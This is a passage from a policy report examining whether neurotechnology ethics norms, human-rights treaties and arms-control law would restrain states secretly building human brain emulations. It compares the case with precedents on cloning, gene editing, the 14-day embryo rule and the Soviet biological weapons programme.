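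Animal-welfare law wouldn't restrain this scanning either. The main American statute excludes fish, insects and mice bred for research, although laboratories with federal health funding have to follow separate rules for vertebrates. European law covers fish and mice but not flies. Even where these rules apply, they are about pain and the number of animals used, and a mouse doesn't suffer more because its brain map will later be used to help emulate a human brain.

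Monkeys might be an exception, if a programme decided it needed to work on them before moving on to people. The Asilomar participants noted that primate research is a national priority in some regions while others are banning it. A country with strict rules might have to skip that step or pay a partner abroad to do it.

### Brain tissue grown in the laboratory

Organoids might help an emulation programme learn how living human neurons behave, but they are a poor guide to the brain's wiring because, as Shapson-Coe and colleagues point out, they lack the layers of a real cortex. They are more interesting as a precedent, since the people who oversee organoid research already have to ask when something made in a laboratory might start to matter morally.

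The Asilomar Conference took place in California on 10–12 November 2025, the same week that UNESCO adopted its Recommendation. Nita Farahany, who had co-chaired UNESCO's expert group, is on the attendance list. Organoids can now contain one or two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain has, and laboratories have kept some alive for nearly two years. Researchers also join several into "assembloids" or transplant them into animals.

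The International Society for Stem Cell Research already sorts experiments into those that scientists need only report, those that need specialised review and those they should not do. Organoids in a dish need only be reported, however complex they become. The society has substantially revised its guidelines just three times in 18 years.

The conference's report recommends a two- to three-year process to draft practical guidelines, monitor the field and design an organisation to continue the work. The conference did not produce a new scale, but one proposal was for "review triggers", combinations of size, complexity and function that would make an ethical review compulsory. In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) warns that more complex models will probably replicate more of what a brain does. It identifies gaps in governance and makes nine recommendations.

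Review triggers would be easier to apply to emulations than to organoids in one respect, because an emulation's builders have a record of how many neurons it has and how they connect. But neuron count alone would be a bad trigger. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) mentions a supercomputer model of the human cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons. That is most of the neurons in a human brain, but some people born without a cerebellum are plainly conscious. A rule based on neuron counts would require review of the cerebellum model but not of a complete mouse emulation.

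Function is a better test, and a human emulation would meet it immediately. The Asilomar participants thought today's organoids were unlikely to be conscious because they lack the connections between the thalamus and cortex that seem essential in mammals. Organoids also have no senses and no way to act on the world unless researchers transplant them. A successful emulation would reproduce those connections and have a real or simulated body, so the reasoning that reassures people about organoids should worry them about emulations. Grading would be most useful for the partial models that come first, such as a working visual cortex or a mouse emulation that runs for a minute.

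Enforcement would be the weak part of these protections. The working groups wanted "light touch" guidance, with journals and funders encouraging compliance. But the defence ministry in the test programme has its own money and doesn't want to publish, so journals and funders would have little influence over it. One group complained that nobody knows how much organoid research is going on, even in open science.

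### Could an emulation hold neurorights?

Existing law almost certainly does not extend these protections to a copied human brain. The OECD protects natural persons, UNESCO's August draft refers to the dignity of "every human being", and Chile's amendment concerns the use of technology on people. A legislature could change this, since the law already treats companies as persons and New Zealand has given legal personality to a river. But Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred legal personhood for artificial intelligence. A court in either state would have to decide whether a copied brain is artificial intelligence, though Utah's law also excludes inanimate objects, which would probably rule out personhood for the copy either way.

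The moral question is much more open. In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposes that people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly, because being kind to something that feels nothing is a much smaller mistake than tormenting something that does. Starting with animals, he argues that a laboratory that would give a real mouse painkillers should do the same for an emulated one, which is easier because software can block pain without side effects. He also warns that the first human emulations may be damaged or distressed.

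Other philosophers reach similar conclusions with a different argument. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2014 that two beings with the same functions and the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. It is harder to establish whether an emulation would have the same experiences. David Chalmers offers a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person behaves normally throughout, and it seems odd to suppose that their consciousness fades while they keep insisting everything is fine.

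John Searle objected that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. One can reply that a simulated calculation still gives a real answer, so whether the objection works depends on whether a mind is more like a storm or a calculation. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch argue that consciousness depends on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, and that an ordinary digital computer has the wrong structure even if it simulates a brain perfectly. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness may depend on being alive.

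Any of these views could be right, but they disagree about what matters, and none has enough evidence behind it to justify ignoring an emulation that begs its operators to stop. The emulation's plea would come from a working copy of the processes that make people beg, whereas a chatbot that begs learned the words from human writing.

Treating emulations as full citizens would create its own problems. Carl Shulman and Bostrom have pointed out that if every copy has a vote, whoever can afford the most copies can win an election. This is a good reason to withhold the vote from emulations, but not to permit cruelty to them. Neurorights are mostly about what others may do to a mind, and they would suit emulations rather well, because an operator could read an emulation's thoughts, alter its memories or make it more obedient far more precisely than any headset maker could with a customer.

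### Copying, pausing and deleting

A state that owned an emulation could do all three without breaching the emulation's rights, because emulations currently have none. It is less clear whether a state could own one. UNESCO's August draft said that neural data should not be "subject to proprietary rights", which would have made it awkward for the ministry to claim a connectome as property. That sentence came from a chapter on intellectual property, and Feinholz's outline of the later draft has no such chapter.

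If governments did recognise emulations as persons, copying would need consent, and the donor's signed consent form would not be enough. If the emulation is the same person as the donor, it can change its mind, as any research participant can. If it is a new person, the donor had no authority to agree for it. Either way, the ministry would have to ask the emulation. But consent rules rely on people remembering that they refused, and a ministry that can restore a saved version of the emulation could ask repeatedly, in different ways, and keep the version that agreed.

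Pausing an emulation seems milder. It would notice nothing, like a patient under anaesthetic, but it might wake to find that its wife had died. A pause with no planned end is hard to distinguish from killing. Still, if an emulation is in distress and nobody knows how to repair it, saving its state and switching it off may be the kindest choice.

If an emulation is a person, deleting it to protect a dead donor's privacy would kill it. A widow who sought a deletion order against the ministry, like the one Girardi won against Emotiv, might not want that. The judges would also need to hear from the emulation, and no existing procedure allows it to appear.

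Recognising emulations as persons would threaten the main reason for racing, because a state could no longer treat a thousand copies of an engineer as free labour. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans forced labour but exempts military service, so a government might try to conscript its emulations. It would be easier to deny that they were persons, especially if the government had pooled many donors' brains into one generic model. Such a model would have no relatives to go to court for it, so only the emulation itself would be in a position to object.

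## Do the norms bind military and secret programmes?

UNIDIR found in April 2026 that efforts to govern neurotechnology, including the OECD's and UNESCO's Recommendations, had not yet considered its military uses. This is nearly right, but failing to consider armed forces does not exempt them. The OECD's text contains no exemption for defence ministries. UNESCO's negotiators softened the military passages, but the human rights assessments in their May 2025 draft had no exception for defence. On paper, these norms apply to defence ministries, although almost nobody wrote them with a ministry in mind.

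UNIDIR's finding has one clear exception, which its chart of "selected initiatives" leaves out. In October 2020 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), where members of national parliaments debate human rights, adopted Resolution 2344, *The brain-computer interface*. The resolution singles out dual-use and military work.

The PACE resolution would barely touch the test programme. The Assembly cannot bind governments, and in its companion recommendation it could only ask the Committee of Ministers, which represents member governments, to support work on neurorights. The United States and China do not belong to the Council of Europe, which expelled Russia in 2022. The resolution also mainly covers devices that record from or stimulate a living brain.

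UNIDIR's subject is also narrower than emulation. Its conference report covers headsets, implants and brain scans, which armed forces might use to treat the wounded, pick recruits, train soldiers, monitor them in combat and control access to secrets. An earlier guide, UNIDIR's *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (2025), lists an "arms-race" among the risks, but the term mainly refers to a race to enhance soldiers. The conference report warns that states may pursue these technologies simply to keep pace with rivals, which is also the fear about emulation, but neither document discusses emulated engineers.

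Legal writers have come a little closer. Boothby (2018), in *Synthetic Brain Technologies*, considered the law on "artificial brains" in peace and war, and called them "over the horizon". He thought an artificial brain with human-level cognition would raise more legal issues than a brain-computer interface, because an interface keeps a human at the centre. The discussion has since moved towards interfaces. The posts about Boothby's later book in *Emerging Technologies*, a collection from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, deal with thought-controlled weapons, hacked implants and the questioning of detainees. Lloyd and Lambert (2026), in *Neurotechnology & the law*, find "profound gaps" in the law of war, but these concern enhanced soldiers and altered memories.

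### Human rights when a government pleads security

Human rights treaties bind a state's army and secret services as well as its hospitals, and keeping a programme secret does not suspend them. The United States ratified the main one, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so once again only one of the two most likely rivals has accepted the commitment.

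The Covenant's right to privacy leaves governments a good deal of room to act on security grounds. It forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference, so a government with a statute and a plausible reason has a defence. A government can also suspend the right in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The European Convention on Human Rights goes further and names national security as a ground for limiting privacy.

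Scanning donated brains would probably not breach the donors' privacy under either treaty, because courts generally hold that this right ends at death. Their relatives have a better case. In *Elberte v. Latvia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that Latvia had violated a widow's right to respect for private life and subjected her to degrading treatment. After her husband died in a car crash, forensic staff had removed part of the membrane around his brain without asking her, and it went to a German company that made implants. She learned of this about two years later.

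The institute is in a stronger position than Latvia was, because its donors signed a consent form. But if relatives learned that a ministry was questioning a copy of someone they had lost, they could argue that the form had concealed something essential. The finding of degrading treatment would interest their lawyers most, because a European government can plead national security against a privacy claim but not against a claim of degrading treatment.

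A state also cannot use security to justify restricting freedom of thought. Under the Covenant, it may limit how people act on their beliefs, but not what they think, even in an emergency. The right protects someone who is thinking, so slicing a dead brain does not violate it. Running the emulation could be a gross violation, and the ban on slavery, which no emergency can suspend either, would also apply, but only if the emulation counted as a person. The protections that a racing state could not escape by pleading security therefore depend on whether an emulation is a person, which no court has decided.

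Living research subjects are much better protected. The Covenant bans medical and scientific experiments without free consent, again with no exception for emergencies. A programme would clearly break this ban if it put probes into patients' brains without asking them, but not if the patients were willing.

The Covenant would be hard to enforce in the United States. The US Senate ratified it on the understanding that American courts would not apply it directly, and the United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN's Human Rights Committee. A widow suing the Pentagon would have to rely on domestic law, and the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold the evidence. The Supreme Court set out the modern form of that privilege in 1953, when it let the government withhold an accident report from three widows who had sued over the crash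 of an air force bomber.

### When would an emulation count as a weapon?

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, states that have joined the protocol must check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" they study, develop, acquire or adopt would break international law. China is a party. The United States is not, but the Pentagon has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974.

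The word "study" means that the duty can begin early. Scanning the ten brains would not normally trigger it, because a connectome is not a means of warfare. But it could if the ministry had planned an emulated drone pilot from the beginning, since the scan would then be a step in developing it. Carrying out the duty would then require the ministry's lawyers to know about the scan and the institute's scientists to know about the drone.

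Whether running the models triggers a review depends on what they are used for. An emulation that designs bridges or translates intercepted messages is doing staff work, but one that selects targets is much closer to a weapon. According to UNIDIR, the duty to review extends beyond explosives to platforms and equipment that play a role in carrying out attacks. Koecke's *Merging man and machine* argues that a soldier who fires through a brain-computer interface becomes a means of warfare, and it reviews two such set-ups under Article 36. If a living soldier can be a means of warfare, it is hard to see why an emulated gunner would not be one.

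However, the review would do little to slow development. Reviewers must assess whether using the weapon would be lawful, for instance whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians, but they need not consider whether building it would alarm a rival. The state reviews itself and need not publish the result. An emulated gunner with ordinary human judgement might pass more easily than an autonomous drone, because the reviewers could test it the way they test a recruit.

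### Germs, poisons and emulations

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are the strictest treaties with any bearing on the brain. Both rely on a general-purpose criterion, which bans germs, toxins and toxic chemicals unless a state has them for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or research, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A new poison is therefore covered as soon as somebody invents it. UNIDIR thinks this keeps both treaties up to date, though advances in neuroscience may stretch them and "neuroweapons" may require more specific provisions.

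The institute would handle poisons, since laboratories commonly stain brain tissue for electron microscopes with osmium tetroxide, which can blind people and damage their lungs. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits this because it is research. The preserved brains would not count as weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention, because nobody intends to use them to infect or poison anyone. Running the models would involve no germ or chemical that either treaty could ban.

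The models could still lead to a breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention if the ministry used them to find a drug that incapacitates enemy soldiers, then made it as a weapon. The convention's members also decided in 2021 that police may not spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system. But the convention would ban only the drug. The emulation would be laboratory equipment, which the ministry could keep and use for something else.

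### American and Chinese rules

The Pentagon has adopted the same regulation on human research as America's civilian agencies, and a separate statute bars it from paying for experiments on people who have not consented. Neither rule would cover the test programme, because its donors are dead. The regulation also excludes "authorized operational activities" that support defence, intelligence or other national security missions, and each agency decides which of its activities qualify. A ministry that used its models as analysts would surely classify that work as operational.

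Some members of Congress would still know about a secret American programme. The Pentagon has to report its most closely guarded projects, known as special access programmes, to the defence committees of Congress, or in the most sensitive cases to a few senior members. Those legislators could ask questions and cut the money. This is probably the most effective check in any of the American rules, although it is not a neurotechnology norm. But rival states would learn nothing from it, and the committees might well want the programme to go faster.

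China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for research on brain-computer interfaces in February 2024. They put restoring lost functions ahead of enhancing healthy people, and call for ethics review and informed consent. Because they deal with connecting living brains to machines, they would hardly affect an institute that slices and scans the brains of dead donors. China's general rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, are much more relevant because they cover research that uses human biological samples. Under those rules, a Chinese institute would need an ethics committee's approval before scanning anybody's brain, whereas American research rules would not require such approval if the donor was dead.

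This advantage probably doesn't extend beyond the science ministry. China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, and the country's 2021 Data Security Law leaves the commission to write the rules for military data. A civilian ethics committee could refuse to approve the scanning, but it would have little say over what the army did with a finished model.

Export controls are the strictest rules in either country, and they are aimed at foreigners. In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, citing work that included "purported brain-control weaponry". It has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, revising the rules several times. In 2024 it added some scanning electron microscopes to its control list, but only those designed for imaging computer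 chips. The entry doesn't cover microscopes designed for brain tissue, though the two kinds may have a lot in common.

Both countries also restrict foreign access to biological data. China bars foreign organisations from collecting its citizens' tissue or taking it abroad. Since April 2025, the United States has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China and a few other countries. The rule covers genomes only above 100 people and health records only above 10,000. Ten connectomes would fall far below both thresholds, although each would reveal far more about a person than a health record does.

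A state that enforced every one of these controls would make a rival's programme harder and leave its own alone.

### Nothing to declare and nobody to inspect

Brain scanning has no verification system like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's members must declare certain chemicals and the plants that make them. An international organisation sends inspectors to check the declarations and can refer serious cases to the United Nations. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years.

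No state has to declare how many human brains its laboratories are imaging or admit foreign inspectors to its scanning halls, and no treaty penalises a state for scanning a brain without permission. UNIDIR discusses verification for a different problem, that of a captured soldier whose implant could still summon an air strike. Someone independent needs to confirm that the implant is off.

Inspecting brain scanning would be partly feasible, because both the microscopes and the stored data would be hard to hide. A whole human brain imaged like the Harvard and Google sample would fill about two million petabytes before compression. Operators could claim to be scanning mice, but an inspector could settle that with a DNA test.

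It would be much harder to establish what the scans were for. A hospital consortium mapping a human brain to study dementia would buy the same microscopes and produce the same images as the institute in the test programme. A ban would therefore stop the medical research too. If the work were allowed under inspection, a government could still copy the connectome to a defence ministry's computers after the inspectors left. An agreement would have to control the data from the moment of scanning, perhaps by keeping them in a jointly run archive. States might accept that for ten brains from a hospital, but it is hard to imagine either the United States or China accepting it for data it considered decisive.

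### Proposals to close the gap

UNIDIR recommends four steps. The first is for disarmament bodies to follow science more closely and bring in more scientists. The second is to build on the human rights work, and the third is to use existing forums to examine whether current treaties can cope with neurotechnology. The fourth is to give smaller states a real part in the discussion. These steps are sensible, and most of them consist of discussion. The proposal most relevant to a race is part of the third step, and it is that states voluntarily report research "that has potential military significance".

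Voluntary reports might clear up some misunderstandings. If a government described its "digital twin" project accurately, a rival would have less reason to mistake it for an emulation. But a state trying to win a race could report its research on soldiers' fatigue and omit its microscopes for mapping brains, and nobody would have the right to check.

UNIDIR also proposes export controls designed for neurotechnology, covering interfaces, high-resolution neural sensors and AI models trained on neural data. A microscope that images dead tissue is not obviously a neural sensor, so it would need to be named in the control lists. The report's proposal to protect neural data, with strict rules on storage, reuse and transfers abroad, applies more readily to emulation. Damian Eke, a speaker at the conference, defined such data as including the "structural or functional characteristics of the brain",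 which covers a connectome. UNIDIR would treat the data as a strategic asset, much as some states already treat genomes. That would encourage a government to guard its citizens' brain data from foreigners, but would not necessarily stop the government from using the data.

In April 2025, the UN Human Rights Council asked its Advisory Committee of experts for more detailed guidelines on applying existing rights to neurotechnology, from conception to deployment (*Neurotechnology and human rights*, 2025). The resolution describes neurotechnology as a way of connecting the brain directly to digital networks, which doesn't fit emulation from a sliced brain. It doesn't mention military use, but the mandate doesn't exclude armed forces, so the experts could include them. UNIDIR suggests either extending the guidelines to the military or writing a parallel set.

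The guidelines are due at the Council's 64th session, which should fall in early 2027, since the Council usually meets three times a year and its 62nd session ended in July 2026 (Harm Reduction International, *62nd Session of the Human Rights Council*, 2026). The latest sign of progress is the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Draft programme of work* (2026), which scheduled two closed drafting meetings and a public discussion of the guidelines for February 2026. Searches in December 2026 found no published draft.

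They will probably appear, since nobody on the Council opposed the request strongly enough to call for a vote. But support for them is weaker among the states that matter most. The UN's record of the draft resolution, *Neurotechnology and human rights*, lists 31 sponsors, including Chile, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, China or Russia. The United States had stopped taking part in the Council two months before the resolution passed.

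A separate UN report comes closer to a prohibition, but in a narrower field. In August 2026 the secretary-general recommended that states ban the coercive use of neurotechnology in their justice systems, including tools that claim to read memories. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) adds that he wants clear limits on storing, reusing and sharing neural data, and that none of these recommendations bind governments. The proposed ban might apply if police questioned an emulation about a crime its donor had witnessed, depending on who counts as being coerced, but it would not apply to a defence ministry because it covers only justice systems.

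| Proposal | Covers emulation? | Applies to the state's own military? | Demands something costly? | Would anyone notice a breach? | Would a breach cost anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting of research | If states choose to include it | Yes | Only if reports are candid | Rarely | No |
| Human Rights Council guidelines | Doubtful for dead donors | Not excluded | Possibly, on consent | Rarely | Criticism |
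| Military version of the guidelines | Depends on the wording | Yes | Possibly | Rarely | Criticism |
| Export controls | Only if they list the right equipment | No, mainly a rival's | Yes, for the rival | Sometimes, through suppliers | Fines or prison for exporters |
| Ban on coercive use in justice | Only in police work or trials | Only in military justice | Yes | Sometimes, in open court | Depends on national law |
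| Declared and inspected scanning sites | Yes | Yes, if the treaty has no defence exemption | Yes | Yes for scanning, hardly for running | Depends on the sanctions |

The last row is hypothetical, because nobody seems to have drafted such a treaty. The nearest proposal is the convention that Yuste and Goering called for in 2017, which had no provisions for inspecting microscopes. Export controls have the best prospects. They are the only proposal in the table that a racing state would want, and governments already have the officials, lists and penalties and can act without a rival's agreement.

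Talks about military neurotechnology could begin in several places. The UN Security Council held a meeting on neurotechnology in 2024, and delegates have occasionally raised neuroscience in meetings on the biological and chemical weapons treaties. In UN (2025), a brief by the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board, experts suggested discussing human enhancement in the main security bodies. But groups working on neurotechnology norms tend to leave defence to others. The European Institute of Bioethics' *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, a set of recommendations to the European Commission, expressly excludes warfare. UNIDIR acknowledges that military neurotechnology is "not yet on the global agenda".

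UNIDIR calls the present a rare opportunity to set rules before the technology matures. This is a fair point for emulation, because states could most easily agree to inspections of scanning halls while none is known to have one, and nobody would have to open a secret programme or give up a lead. But a government with no programme and no evidence of a rival's has little reason to spend years negotiating inspections, and by the time it had a reason, it would probably also have a secret programme to protect.

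## Have non-binding norms restrained states in comparable fields?

Human cloning and embryo research offer encouraging precedents for soft law on brain emulation. Nobody has credibly reported cloning a human being, although most of the international texts against it are non-binding. Embryo researchers still stop their experiments at 14 days because of a limit that began as committees' advice. But even a binding treaty did not stop the Soviet Union, which had signed it, from secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history. It is also hard to name a leading state that has built its AI differently because of advice from the OECD or UNESCO.

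The four cases were chosen because each resembles emulation in some way, so they can show how some non-binding norms succeeded but not how often such norms succeed. In cloning and embryo research, norms mostly helped governments control scientists, whereas in an emulation race the governments themselves would need to be controlled.

### Human cloning

In 1996, Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The next year, UNESCO's member states adopted a declaration on the human genome that rejected the reproductive cloning of people, in which a cloned embryo grows into a baby. In 2001, France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning.

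Governments failed to agree on a treaty against human cloning. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes four years of argument, almost all of it about therapeutic cloning, in which researchers take stem cells from a cloned embryo instead of letting it develop. Some governments feared that a treaty that banned only the cloning of babies would imply approval of therapeutic cloning. Others wanted to pursue therapeutic cloning and would not sign a treaty that banned it.

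In March 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asks states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, so a government that sees no incompatibility can still allow cloning. A press release records delegates' statements after the vote (United Nations, 2005). China voted against the declaration but said it would continue to oppose reproductive cloning and strictly control therapeutic cloning. Britain, Japan and South Korea also voted against it, and each said the declaration would not change its policy. Singapore's delegate complained that the original plan for a treaty had been "hijacked", even though everyone still agreed that reproductive cloning should be banned.

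The cloning declaration allows an unusually direct comparison because it covered both reproductive cloning, which no government wanted, and therapeutic cloning, which several governments valued. No government has pursued reproductive cloning, but those that valued therapeutic cloning announced on the day the declaration was adopted that they would ignore it. The simplest explanation is that governments followed their interests in both cases.

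The timing also suggests that the 2005 declaration deserves little credit. Pattinson and Caulfield (2004), in *Variations and voids*, surveyed thirty countries a few months before the vote and found only seven without legislation on cloning. Germany had banned human cloning in 1990, before Dolly the cloned sheep was born. UNESCO's 1997 declaration has a better claim to influence, since many of the national laws came after it. But those laws also came after the news about Dolly, which may have been enough to prompt them.

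Revulsion and danger may also explain the restraint. Cloning often fails in animals, and Langlois found that people on both sides of the ethical debate mostly agreed it would be too risky to try in humans. A lack of technical ability is a weaker explanation than it used to be, because researchers in Shanghai cloned two macaques in 2018 and no human clone has followed.

States also have very little to gain from human cloning. A clone of a brilliant engineer starts as a baby, needs more than twenty years of food and schooling, and may not choose to become an engineer. An emulation would already be trained, which might give states a reason to race that they never had with cloning.

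UNESCO's later efforts suggest that a treaty on emulation would be hard to reach, because governments could not agree on one against reproductive cloning even though almost none of them wanted to do it. An expert group recommended a binding convention on cloning in 2008, withdrew the idea in 2009 and revived it in 2010. The United States, Germany and Brazil resisted, and UNESCO dropped the matter in 2011. By 2015 governments had become more favorable to a ban, but in 2017 Langlois found no practical progress.

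### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm and then starting a pregnancy, so that the child could pass the change on. Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* summarises a 2020 survey of 106 countries. Seventy prohibited the practice, five more prohibited it with possible exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it. The centre, which campaigns for controls on genetic technology, took the count as a sign that a global agreement could be within reach. It may be, but a country gives up very little by banning the practice if none of its clinics could edit an embryo.

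In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells, because their father had the virus. At the time, China prohibited such editing through guidelines. Of 39 countries surveyed, *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* counts 25 that banned human genome editing by legislation and four, including China, that relied on guidelines, which are harder to enforce.

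The guidelines did not prevent the births. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reports that the ethics committee at the institution involved did not follow the rules, and that members of such committees often had no relevant training. The authorities prosecuted He under a law against practising medicine without a licence, and he received a three-year sentence in December 2019.

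China then amended its civil code and criminal law to ban implanting edited human embryos, and set up a national committee on the ethics of science, which is the kind of response supporters of soft law hope for. Under guidelines from July 2024, clinical research on heritable editing is currently "irresponsible and not allowed", although Zou and colleagues find the guidelines friendlier to innovation than earlier policies.

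International norms may well have contributed to China's reform. He Jiankui's announcement came just before a summit in Hong Kong, where the organisers said the risks were too great for clinical trials, and scientists abroad had already accused China of lax regulation. But China gave up almost nothing it valued. Its laboratories can still edit embryos that will not be implanted, as laboratories in Britain and the United States can, and its companies can still develop gene therapies. There was little demand for the medical practice it gave up, and the reform repaired the reputation of an industry the government wanted to promote.

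Few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on a genetic disease. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would almost certainly pass a disorder to every embryo. Most other couples at risk can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark also reports that Max Berry, a biotech founder, told an audience in Berkeley that curing disease offered no real benefit and that the interesting use was to make children taller or smarter. Experts doubt that editing could do much for a trait as complex as intelligence. If they are wrong, governments might start to see embryo editing as strategically valuable.

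Companies are already testing the ban. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the New York start-up Origin Genomics thinks it may be time to reconsider the ban. The reporter Katherine Long told KQED that another company, Preventive, was looking at other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. Professional opinion has loosened too. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

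Three gene- and cell-therapy associations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing in May 2025 and repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the most precise editing tools, told Undark that its written licences forbid using them to modify the human germline. Such a contract can stop a start-up that needs the licence, but it would be much less use against a defence ministry, which could ignore the patent in secret.

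Research on editing human embryos continues. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* describes work by a Columbia University team on embryos not meant for pregnancy, and quotes a scientist as saying that "the cat's out of the bag". In Britain, the University of Cambridge announced similar research and said that the law does not currently permit clinical use. Research and clinical use require the same skills and equipment, so a country that bans only clinical use still moves closer to being able to do it through its research.

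He Jiankui's breach came to light when it did largely because he wanted the credit. The twins would have looked like any other babies, and their parents had good reason to keep quiet. By contrast, the defence ministry in the test programme wants engineers and analysts, and it can have them without telling anybody.

### Fourteen days

The 14-day rule bars researchers from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than two weeks after fertilisation. An American advisory board proposed the limit in 1979. A British committee led by Mary Warnock adopted it in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990.

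Warnock's committee needed a limit that people with incompatible views of the embryo could accept. *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts* explains that the committee declined to say whether or when an embryo becomes a person. It relied instead on a visible event, the appearance at about day 14 of the primitive streak, a faint line along which the body begins to form. Warnock defended the number by saying that "everyone can count to 14". *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* gives this simplicity much of the credit for the rule's international spread and for public trust in the research.

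For most of its history, however, the 14-day rule restrained nobody, because no one knew how to keep an embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days (Greely 2022, *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*).

The 14-day limit on growing human embryos was first seriously tested in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and then stopped. British law required the Cambridge team to stop. No US federal law set the limit, so the decision of the New York team, at Rockefeller University, is better evidence for soft law. Its members could expect trouble with their university, funders and journals if they continued, and they may simply have agreed with the rule.

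Scientists have since sought a longer limit instead of breaking the 14-day one. In 2021 the stem-cell society dropped its fixed limit and recommended public discussion of longer experiments. Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, has recommended that the government extend the limit because researchers can increasingly keep embryos alive past 14 days. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found a strong case for extending it to at most 30 days, under strict conditions. Greely favours basing the limit on when embryos are most useful to research, which he puts at the first four or five weeks.

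Sceptics can fairly say that the 14-day limit on embryo research began to shift as soon as it constrained researchers. But researchers who could have carried on have waited about ten years while committees deliberated, and a delay that long would slow an emulation race considerably. The comparison is limited, though, because embryologists had no reason to cheat. A secret experiment on day 20 would gain them nothing, since its value lies in publication, and no military wanted the results.

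Researchers also found that the rule does not fit some work. Embryo models grown from stem cells can skip stages and develop on an unpredictable timetable, so a regulator learns very little from counting days. A limit on emulating "a human brain" could be similarly hard to apply to a model that pools data from many donors.

Today's neurotechnology norms are in roughly the same position as the 14-day rule in 1995, when no lab could culture a human embryo for that long. No state can scan and run a human brain, so every state complies with any limit on doing so. That compliance is not evidence of how the norms would perform once the technology worked.

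### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention is binding, so it should be a stronger restraint than any recommendation. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972 and was one of its three depositaries, along with Britain and the United States. Around 1973 the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, but its scientists worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

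The treaty had no inspectors, and equipment such as fermenters can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some distinguished American scientists found that plausible for years. The United States raised its suspicions with Moscow but never took the case to the UN Security Council, though the treaty allowed it to. Western governments got their first detailed inside account in 1989, when the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

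The Soviet Union kept its program partly because it feared being cheated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying about having stopped. In fact, President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks. So the treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union, and the United States had given up the weapons before the treaty existed. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear arms.

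The treaty therefore deserves some credit for the small number of known programmes, but less than that number might suggest. Most governments never tried to build these weapons, and the treaty made them shameful enough that the Soviet Union had to hide its programme. Secrecy was expensive and kept Soviet scientists from learning openly from colleagues abroad. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

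The test programme closely resembles Biopreparat, with a civilian institute in front, a ministry behind it and equipment that has a legitimate medical use. Even its size might not expose it. By the LessWrong post's estimate, a state would need 15,000 to 40,000 workers to scan all ten brains in a year, and the Soviet Union kept a programme of about that size largely hidden for some fifteen years. Commercial satellites and online job histories would make such secrecy harder now. However, a leaked connectome would cause no deaths, so it would not leave bodies in hospitals as the Sverdlovsk leak did.

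### AI principles from the same two bodies

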